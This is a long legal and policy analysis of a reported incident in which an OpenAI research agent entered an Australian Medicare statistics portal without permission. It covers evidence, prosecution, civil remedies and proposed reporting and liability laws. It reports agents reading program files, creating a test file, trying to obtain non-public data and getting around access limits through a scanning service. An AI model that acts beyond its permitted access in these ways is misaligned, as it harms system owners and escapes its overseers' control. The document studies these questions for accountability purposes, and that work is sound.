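Services Australia may be able to prove most of the physical elements from its own records, if it still has them. Many organisations delete server logs after 90 days. If the portal did the same, it would have deleted the entries for 19 June on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email arrived and two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability. Nobody has said publicly how long the portal kept its logs or whether staff saved them in time.

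The archived pages may help OpenAI. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the portal's own code directed the statistics service to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may only have used the address the site gave it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the incident was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

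OpenAI's email to Services Australia is hard to reconcile with such an innocent explanation. An open address for statistics might explain how the agent reached the server, but not why it could read program files and create a test file there. Still, the defence would use the archived code to argue that no access control system protected the files. To answer that, prosecutors would need an expert to compare the code with the agent's log.

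### Getting OpenAI's records

The easiest way to get the records is to ask OpenAI for them. In its email of 10 September, the company offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", and the rapid review suggests that it has been helpful since. But while OpenAI cooperates voluntarily, it decides what to hand over, and it may hand over less once its lawyers expect a charge.

On 10 August, the American congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of its July incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar's office wrote to Altman that the response was insufficient because the company had not released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The response did reveal security errors, according to the letter, but a prosecutor would need the logs themselves.

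If OpenAI gave its logs to the National Cyber Security Coordinator or the Australian Signals Directorate, it might argue that prosecutors could not use them. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a "limited use" rule for information that businesses give the Coordinator after an incident, with a matching rule for the Signals Directorate. Parliament wanted businesses to be able to ask for help without handing evidence to their regulators. OpenAI's argument could well fail, because Parliament designed the rule for victims of cyber incidents. The Australian Federal Police could avoid the dispute by collecting the same records directly from OpenAI.

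If OpenAI refused to hand over its records, the police could use mutual legal assistance, through which governments collect evidence for each other's criminal cases. Australia and the United States have had a treaty for this since the 1990s. The Attorney-General's Department would send a request to the US Justice Department, which could ask a federal court to order OpenAI to produce the records.

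This is the most promising way to compel OpenAI in a criminal case, but it is slow. A review group appointed by President Barack Obama found in 2013 that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A request has to explain the suspected offence and why the records matter. Asking for the log, prompt and staff messages for one run on 18 June would be reasonable, but asking to search all 50 petabytes would lead to a long argument. The United States can also refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, and it might be reluctant to release details of what an unreleased model can do.

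Since January 2024, a newer agreement between the two countries has let Australian authorities send orders for electronic data directly to American technology companies, without going through the Justice Department. It is almost useless here because it covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum under section 478.1 is two. Section 477.2 has a ten-year maximum and would qualify, but the evidence for that offence is weak.

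Even a charge under section 477.2 would not solve the problem, because Australia may not use the agreement to target American companies or people in the United States. The agreement also covers only data that a company handles as a service provider, such as a customer's emails or an Australian fraud suspect's ChatGPT conversations. The log of OpenAI's own experiment is an internal business record.

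A civil suit is another way to compel OpenAI to disclose evidence. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* mentions subpoenas and discovery, in which a court orders one side to disclose relevant documents to the other, as ways to learn more after a data breach. An Australian court could order OpenAI to disclose the prompt and the log. If OpenAI refused, the court could strike out its defence, a threat that would matter to a company that wants to do business in Australia.

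The Commonwealth might be able to obtain documents from OpenAI before suing. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, an American court can order a company in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign case. The US Supreme Court held in *Intel v AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have begun, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. The Commonwealth could therefore apply to the federal court in San Francisco while it was still deciding whether to sue. The judge could refuse or narrow the order, particularly if the Commonwealth seemed to be searching for a claim rather than gathering evidence for one it had already worked out.

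The government could not freely give the police documents it obtained through discovery. The High Court confirmed in *Hearne v Street* (2008) that a party that gets documents through compulsory court processes may use them only for that case, unless the court gives permission or they become evidence in open court. Suing over a modest clean-up bill to find evidence of a crime would be a poor strategy, and OpenAI could challenge the suit as an abuse of process.

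Whichever method Australia used, OpenAI could withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. It could not withhold documents just because they might incriminate it, since companies lack that protection in both countries. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review in August. Its lawyers may have commissioned some of the reports from that review, and those could stay secret. The agent's log from June would probably be harder to withhold because it existed before any lawyer was involved.

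### What OpenAI told parliament

OpenAI did not attend a Senate hearing on AI on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) had reported it would not. Five days later, Jason Kwon appeared in Sydney before the federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Pearlman reports that Altman had declined to appear.

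In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon apologised and said OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to". A week earlier, the company's post had used the words "not authorised to". The post's wording is an admission that OpenAI lacked permission. Kwon's wording concerns a different part of a case, OpenAI's instructions to the models, and supports its defence that nobody intended the break-in.

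Most of Kwon's concessions were about what OpenAI did after it found the breach. According to Information Age, he said the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and promised that it would notify others promptly. In the published accounts, he did not concede that anyone at OpenAI had known about the entry in June or that the company had run the test carelessly. He also suggested that Australian organisations spend more to protect their websites from agents. That is sensible advice, but OpenAI would make a similar argument if it wanted a court to reduce the Commonwealth's damages.

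The published accounts of the hearing mention no offer of compensation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already committed funding to improve cyber defences and promised a local response task force. These commitments may help Australia, but they do not reimburse Services Australia for the investigation.

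Kwon's testimony is probably unusable against OpenAI in court. Section 16 of the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 (Cth) prevents courts from using what a witness tells a parliamentary committee to prove a fact or draw inferences about the witness's intentions. The rule lets witnesses speak freely, so it covers apologies as well as denials. A prosecutor would instead rely on statements OpenAI made elsewhere, such as the September email and post. The email is still usable even though Gallagher tabled it, because Services Australia has the original.

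### Whether to prosecute

Under the Prosecution Policy of the Commonwealth, a prosecutor must first decide whether the evidence offers reasonable prospects of conviction. The prosecutor considers whether a prosecution would be in the public interest only if it does, so public anger cannot justify a prosecution when the evidence is insufficient.

On the published evidence, a charge under section 478.1 would fail the first test in the prosecution policy, which requires more than an arguable case. The prosecution can probably prove the access and the lack of permission, but it can't name anyone who knew about the entry while it was happening. Its remaining argument, which a court might accept, relies on an untested reading of the Criminal Code's rules on corporate culture.

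Police need much less evidence to start an investigation than to prosecute, and the case for investigating is stronger. OpenAI holds the messages and alerts that could show what its staff knew, and mutual legal assistance is available only for criminal matters. If the police wait for proof of knowledge before investigating, they may never get it. A referral would let them ask for a small set of records from 18 June and close the case if those records showed nothing.

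Toby Walsh goes further and says Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company". Dana McKay told Information Age that letting the hack go "unchallenged" would "set a poor social precedent", because more such attacks are likely. Mehreen Faruqi, a Greens senator, said companies like OpenAI would not take taskforces seriously but would "respond to strength". These are arguments about deterrence, which the policy treats as part of the public interest. McKay's is the easiest to accept, since a police investigation or a demand for payment would also count as a challenge.

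The limited harm counts against a prosecution. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach "relatively minor", and Albanese said in November that its direct implications were minor, although he considered the breach serious. The maximum fine would also be trivial for OpenAI. Prosecutors have limited staff, and a trial with technical experts and witnesses from California could occupy them for years.

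A prosecution might also discourage other companies from reporting break-ins that their victims have not noticed. A company might believe that a victim has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a break-in without being told. If every discovered or reported break-in led to a charge, reporting it would raise the chance of a charge from 5 to 100 per cent, and a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to report it.

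The concern that prosecution would discourage companies from disclosing breaches is serious, but it should not give them immunity. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to report, so prosecuting it would not punish a prompt disclosure. Companies also already have reasons to fear disclosure whatever Australia does, because OpenAI faces a lawsuit in California and a federal consumer protection investigation. Prosecutors can consider a company's cooperation when deciding whether to charge it, and courts can reduce its sentence for cooperating.

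The decision to prosecute would probably depend more on the evidence than on the public interest. If investigators found that a manager had watched the agent enter the internal files and let it continue, a prosecution would be justified even though the harm was small, because a large company would have knowingly intruded on a government system. If they found nothing like that, the evidence would be too weak to charge anyone.

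The policy also bars prosecutors from considering political advantage or embarrassment to the government. That restriction matters here because the government wants a close relationship with OpenAI. PM&C recommends engaging with OpenAI's Australian taskforce, exploring staff exchanges with leading AI developers and encouraging them to set up research in Australia. Ministers may reasonably pursue these aims, but they are not reasons for or against charging OpenAI.

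### Whether to sue

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI over the July attack. A private company can choose not to pursue a good claim for commercial reasons, such as avoiding legal costs or preserving a business relationship. Hugging Face's decision did not prevent California from suing over the same attack. Likewise, if Services Australia decided not to seek money from OpenAI, the Director of Public Prosecutions could still bring a charge, although the victim's attitude is a factor under the prosecution policy.

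The Commonwealth has a reason to sue that Hugging Face lacks. Its agencies run many public websites, and a ruling that AI developers owe website owners a duty of care would help with later breaches. But a court might rule the other way, and this breach would make a weak test case because the loss was small and purely financial.

The money alone hardly justifies a trial. The earlier hypothetical claim of A$300,000 fell to A$225,000 after a deduction for the agency's own carelessness. If the Commonwealth had a 60 per cent chance of winning, the claim would be worth A$135,000 on average. The Commonwealth's lawyers and experts could easily cost more than that, and in Australia the loser usually also pays part of the winner's costs.

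The Legal Services Directions 2017, which govern how the Commonwealth conducts litigation, require it to consider other ways of resolving a dispute before going to court. A negotiated payment seems better than suing. Services Australia would add up its documented costs and ask OpenAI to pay them. OpenAI has publicly apologised and would have little reason to fight over such a sum.

A settlement would not create a precedent, and it could not include a promise that nobody would be prosecuted, because ministers do not control the decision to prosecute. But it could require OpenAI to hand over the prompt and the agent's log. The Commonwealth should ask for both even if OpenAI offers to pay the whole bill, and should refuse any term that would stop it giving them to the police.

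## Finding the gaps in reporting duties and liability rules

Services Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. According to Stone, OpenAI discovered the entry after 54 days, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the agency. No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the breach, so the 30-day delay was probably lawful.

A reporting duty could have shortened only the second delay, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. Parliament could shorten the first delay only by requiring developers to watch their agents or read the logs promptly, and no Australian statute requires this either.

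### Why Australia's reporting laws did not apply

Three federal statutes require organisations to report certain cyber incidents.

| Statute | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act 1988 | Agencies and businesses that hold personal information | Unauthorised access, disclosure or loss that is likely to cause someone serious harm | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
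| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Whoever is responsible for a critical infrastructure asset | A cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours for the most serious incidents, 72 hours for others |
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million, and some infrastructure operators | Paying a ransom or extortion demand | 72 hours |

All three put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident. That made sense when intruders were criminals, since nobody expects criminals to report their own intrusions. OpenAI is an unusual intruder because it has a security team and lawyers, and is willing to apologise to protect its reputation.

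The Privacy Act probably binds OpenAI, which does business in Australia, but its reporting scheme covers only personal information that an organisation holds. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI's email reported no evidence of access to personal information. Even if the agent had broken into patient records, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which in August knew nothing about the intrusion. OpenAI knew, but would have had no duty to tell the patients. If the agent had copied their records into OpenAI's logs, the company would have held them too, but its duty to report would probably have begun only if somebody got into those logs without permission.

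The critical infrastructure law covers assets in particular sectors, such as power stations, water utilities and hospitals with intensive care units. A website for health statistics does not obviously fall under it. If a commercial data centre hosted the portal, the host might have had its own duty to report, but only after it learned of the incident.

The Cyber Security Act is the least relevant of these laws, despite its name. Its reporting duty concerns ransom and extortion payments (Protiviti, 2026), and nobody demanded money from Services Australia. The Act also established the Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents without assigning blame. The board could study the breach, but its review would come far too late to serve as a useful warning.

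Negligence is therefore the Commonwealth's most plausible legal complaint about the late warning.

### Altman's meeting with Marles

OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a public inbox. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts OpenAI's Australian workforce at roughly 75, and notes that the company had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists since July. Sam Altman had also met Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, before OpenAI notified the government. Marles has said he did not know what Altman personally knew at the time.

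The meeting has no legal significance if Altman had not yet heard about the breach. Even if he had heard and kept quiet, he probably broke no law, because companies have no general duty to volunteer bad news to a minister.

Section 137.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to give the Commonwealth information while knowing that it is misleading, including by omission. Assuring Marles that OpenAI's agents had caused no trouble in Australia could qualify if Altman knew otherwise. Nobody has reported that he gave such an assurance.

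A reporting duty on the company would make Altman's personal knowledge much less important. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and a deadline could run from then whether or not anyone had told the chief executive.

### What American states require

Several American states have passed laws specifically about advanced AI. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or US$1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risks.

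The portal breach falls far below the first two thresholds. It injured nobody, and if the clean-up cost A$400,000, the invented figure from the negligence example, the damage would have to be at least 2,500 times greater to qualify. Including the other organisations would still leave the total far too low, since 100 incidents of that size would cost A$40 million.

California's SB 53 is somewhat broader than the summary suggests, because it also covers a loss of control over a model that causes a single death or injury, but that makes no difference here.

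Deception is the only threshold that needs much thought. SB 53 concerns a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that exploits a flaw in a server might loosely be said to trick the server, but that alone would not meet this threshold. OpenAI apparently missed the portal entry because nobody was reading the logs, and no published evidence suggests that the agent hid anything from the company.

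Even if SB 53 had applied, it would not have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia. The law requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI would have had until 26 August to notify that office, which might or might not have told the Australian government. New York's law was not due to take effect until January 2027.

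Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify under these laws, according to *Media Monitor*. Lawmakers could lower the threshold by requiring a prompt report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, and a periodic summary of failed attempts. The summary would help keep officials from receiving too many trivial reports. Transluce found thousands of requests in which agents used a web scanning service to get around access limits, and a separate report on each would be useless. Under this rule, the portal entry would need its own report, and the failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would appear in the summary.

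### OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework

OpenAI has published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour it did not intend. In a separate incident report in September, it said it had paused some work with its most capable models while it checked their controls. Stone gives the company some credit for both steps but argues that governments cannot rely on disclosure until it is a legal duty.

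The framework gives an affected organisation no legal right to a warning. OpenAI wrote it, decides whether an incident meets its terms, and can change those terms. Jason Kwon promised parliament that the company would notify others promptly, but his promise also creates no legal right and sets no deadline.

OpenAI applied its own threshold when it decided that the incident at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not require disclosure, although the agent had tried to get non-public data. The company may have had a good reason, but the Institute could not challenge the decision without knowing about the incident.

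OpenAI has also controlled what outsiders can learn. It disclosed its agents' activity on the German wiki only after outside researchers had found it. According to *Media Monitor*, the company brought in researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but restricted their access, limited the length of their investigation and kept the final say over publication.

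A published promise can still have legal consequences, because the Australian Consumer Law, like the rules the US Federal Trade Commission enforces, prohibits misleading conduct in trade. But Services Australia was not a customer relying on the promise, so it would struggle to show that the broken promise caused its loss.

### Australia's planned legislation

The government was considering a reporting duty before the public knew about the breach. cmwlsn's *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026), a reporter's newsletter post of 18 September, noted that draft national AI standards included one. Albanese's office learned of the breach about a day later, and he disclosed it on 24 September.

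On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the rules would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the government would consider requiring these companies to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
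- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

None of this is law yet. Information Age's 1 December report on the tabled documents still described the legislation as due in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted that the government had set no date for introducing a bill. The review was more cautious than Albanese, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Its recommendation covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so a developer might have to report an agent that misbehaved without breaching a system.

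When a journalist asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed rules, he did not answer directly. The notification duty seems the easiest to apply, since 30 days is not rapid. OpenAI probably also fell short on security controls if it gave an unreleased model a live connection and had no working alarm. A rule that applied only to released products would not cover the breach, so the reference to development is important.

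If Parliament had adopted a 72-hour limit that ran from discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, 57 days after the entry instead of 84. If the portal deleted its server logs after 90 days, Services Australia would have had almost five weeks instead of one to save the logs from 19 June. But the agent's entry would still have gone unnoticed for 54 days. Only the duty to maintain security controls could address that delay, and only if the regulator interpreted the duty to include monitoring.

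Under the plan, a company would notify only the Australian government, which would then have to pass the warning on to the system's owner. That should be simple for Services Australia, which is a federal agency. It may be harder for the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, which belongs to a state, and for private businesses, which will be most of the victims of future break-ins. The plan could also require the developer to notify the owner directly, which would take one more email.

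The review also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses, similar to the "limited use" rule for information that businesses give the government after a cyber attack. This might encourage companies to report early. It could also make prosecution harder, because under a strict version of the rule prosecutors might be unable to use an email like OpenAI's of 10 September. Parliament could limit the protection to companies that report on time, which would have excluded OpenAI.

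Prins Ralson, chief executive of the professional body ACS, which publishes Information Age, asked where the staff to carry out the plan would come from. The AI Safety Institute would assess models, but somebody would also have to read incident reports and judge whether a company had left anything out.

### Removing the need to prove intent

Reporting rules would not settle who pays or who is guilty. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI would make a similar argument under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, which requires intention and knowledge.

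The review recommended considering criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new regulations, or a new offence of failing to prevent harm. Other options would change what a prosecutor or a victim has to prove.

| Possible rule | What the other side must prove about OpenAI's fault | Likely result for the portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability access offence | Nothing at first, although OpenAI could raise defences | Conviction likely if the files were restricted data |
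| Offence of failing to prevent harm | That OpenAI did not take reasonable steps, unless Parliament reverses the burden | Conviction plausible |
| Developer liability when no user was at fault | Nothing | OpenAI pays, if the rule covers purely financial loss |
| Compulsory payment of clean-up costs | Nothing | OpenAI pays the reasonable cost of investigating |

A new offence would not ordinarily apply to the June breach. The High Court held in *Polyukhovich v Commonwealth* (1991) that Parliament can create retrospective crimes, but it very rarely does, and a small file on a statistics server is a weak reason to make an exception. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the breach, but no prosecutor has announced such a decision.

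The simplest change would be to keep the physical elements of section 478.1 and make liability for them strict. A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI caused unauthorised access to restricted data, but not what anyone at the company intended or knew. The dispute over how the portal protected its files would remain.

Strict liability would also let OpenAI use two defences. The first covers an honest and reasonable mistake, but only if the person actually considered the facts, so a researcher who never thought about where the agent might go could not rely on it. The second, in section 10.1, covers events outside the defendant's control that the defendant could not reasonably have guarded against. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it lacked control over an agent running on its own computers. Even so, the trial would depend largely on what precautions were reasonable, and once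 OpenAI had pointed to some evidence for the defence, the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The main objection to strict liability is that it would convict people who did nothing wrong, such as a consumer whose chatbot breaks into the portal or a student whose program accidentally collects a protected page.

Parliament could address this by limiting the offence to companies that develop or operate autonomous agents. That would protect the consumer and the student, and strict liability would make a conviction easier to get, but the penalty would matter even less to OpenAI than the present one. Commonwealth drafting guidance generally allows strict liability only for offences without imprisonment, with a maximum of 300 penalty units for a company. At June's rate that is A$99,000, half the present maximum under section 478.1.

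### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, section 70.5A of the Criminal Code has made a company guilty if an associate, such as an employee or contractor, bribes a foreign official for the company's profit or gain. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew about the bribe. The company can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

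Copying the bribery offence directly would fail in this case, because that offence requires an associate to commit a crime, and the agent cannot commit one. Parliament would have to replace the associate's crime with an event, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer.

The rapid review suggested wording for roughly this kind of offence. According to Bot Mutiny, it would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". In the portal case, the prosecution would point to the live internet connection, the missing safeguards and the unread logs. It would not need to prove that an engineer or senior manager was at fault, or rely on an untested theory about corporate culture.

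The wording differs from the bribery law on the burden of proof. If failure to take reasonable steps is an element of the offence, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, using records that OpenAI mostly holds. Under the bribery model, OpenAI would have to prove that its monitoring was adequate, and it would lose if it could not.

OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the breach was not "harmful conduct", citing Albanese's description of its direct implications as minor. An offence based on unauthorised access would avoid an argument about whether reading program files harms anybody.

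The reference to developers is also too narrow. In the example of the Melbourne consultancy that rented OpenAI's model, the suggested offence would cover OpenAI but not the consultancy. A better version would apply to any company that develops or runs an agent, and each company's liability would depend on the steps it could have taken.

Companies will object that the offence makes them criminally liable for failing to predict the behaviour of unpredictable software. After a break-in, any precautions look inadequate, and a cautious company may respond with policies that nobody reads. Reversing the burden of proof makes this worse, because a company with decent procedures but poor records could be convicted.

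That risk is real, but the bribery law suggests a partial solution, because it requires the government to publish guidance on adequate procedures. Similar guidance for AI could name a few precautions, such as using stored web pages for research that does not need a live connection. A developer that followed the guidance would have a good defence even if an agent got out by a route nobody had considered. It is also reasonable to make the company explain its own tests, because it knows far more about them than the police do.

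The penalties would be substantial. A company convicted of failing to prevent bribery faces a maximum of at least 100,000 penalty units, or A$33 million at June's rate. The maximum under section 478.1 is A$198,000. If the court cannot determine the benefit from the bribery offence, the maximum can instead reach 10 per cent of the company's annual turnover.

Toby Walsh doubts that fines will work, since "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Parliament could add a due diligence duty for officers like the one in workplace safety law. Trying the corporate offence first would be sensible, because AI companies would find a maximum fine linked to turnover harder to ignore than the current fixed fines, and because an officer's duty is hard to define until regulators have decided what the company must do.

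### Making developers pay when users are blameless

Bills in New York (S8833) and Rhode Island (H8052) would make developers liable for some harm caused by AI when no user was at fault. Neither appears to have become law. Australia could adopt the idea for civil claims, where it would fill the gap Gabriel Weil identified between liability for employees and liability for agents.

In the portal case, the user was OpenAI's own research team. If the researchers were careless, OpenAI is already liable for their negligence. If they were not, OpenAI would still have to pay under the new rule, and the Commonwealth would not need to argue about stored pages, alerts or what a careful company would have done in June.

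Services Australia would still need to have suffered a type of loss that the statute covered. It would recover nothing under a rule limited to injury and property damage, because the cost of investigating is probably pure economic loss. An Australian version of the statute would have to cover the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion.

The rule would make a bigger difference when the developer and the user are separate parties. A consumer who asks a chatbot for publicly available figures is blameless if it breaks into a system to get them, so the developer would pay for the break-in. If she had asked it to break in, she would be at fault and the developer could rely on her fault in its defence. The Melbourne consultancy falls between these two cases, and courts would spend much of their time deciding whether a business that left its agent unsupervised was a blameless user.

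Developers object that they would have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The burden could be heaviest for those that publish their models' weights (the files needed to run a copy), because they cannot monitor or switch off other people's copies. Some developers might withdraw useful products or stop publishing weights.

But somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer can usually do more to prevent it than the website's owner. In the earlier example, break-ins cost their victims an average of A$6 a run. If OpenAI had to pay that sum regardless of fault, it would have reason to adopt any precaution that saved more than it cost, including ones that no judge or expert witness had thought of. This argument works well for a company that runs its own agents but is weaker for one that publishes its model's weights. In that case, a fair statute would probably shift liability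 to anyone who modified the model or removed its safeguards.

### Compulsory payment of clean-up costs

A narrower rule would require any company whose agent enters a computer without permission to pay the owner's reasonable costs of finding out what happened. New South Wales pollution law already contains something similar. Environmental regulators there can order a polluter to clean up and can recover some of their own costs without first winning a negligence claim.

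Stone argues for such a rule but doesn't propose its terms. If an agency puts off other tasks to investigate a break-in, taxpayers are in effect funding a company's research. Stone adds that any claim about how much time AI saves should factor in the time spent on such investigations.

The rule would suit the portal breach well. OpenAI would owe about A$300,000 of the hypothetical A$400,000 clean-up bill, without any argument about duties of care or pure economic loss. Smaller victims would gain even more. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources as a reason for not suing OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor*. He asked for US$100 million worth of computing power instead.

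Website owners might inflate their bills or neglect security because someone else would pay. Parliament could limit claims to documented costs, exclude the cost of fixing existing weaknesses, and still reduce payments to owners who had missed a routine update.

The more serious objection is that a developer would owe nothing for a break-in that nobody discovered, so it would gain by staying silent. Suppose again that a victim has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the intrusion without help, and that the developer would owe it A$300,000. Reporting costs the developer the full amount, while silence costs it A$15,000 on average. The penalty for concealment would have to be at least A$5.7 million to remove this advantage, because a 5 per cent chance of paying A$6 million in compensation and penalty costs A$300,000 on average.

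The payment rule therefore needs a reporting duty with serious penalties alongside it. A company could avoid a fine of A$5.7 million completely by emailing a report before the deadline, so the penalty is less harsh than it sounds. It would not affect a developer that never reads its logs, unless the deadline ran from when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the break-in.

Parliament would also have to decide whether to cover failed attempts. A security team may spend hours checking that nobody got in, and if the rule covered only successful entries, a body like the Institute of Health and Welfare would have to pay for that work. Paying for every refused request would be unreasonable, because public websites receive suspicious traffic all day. A minimum claim of, say, A$5,000 would exclude most of that traffic while still covering attempts that led to a substantial investigation.
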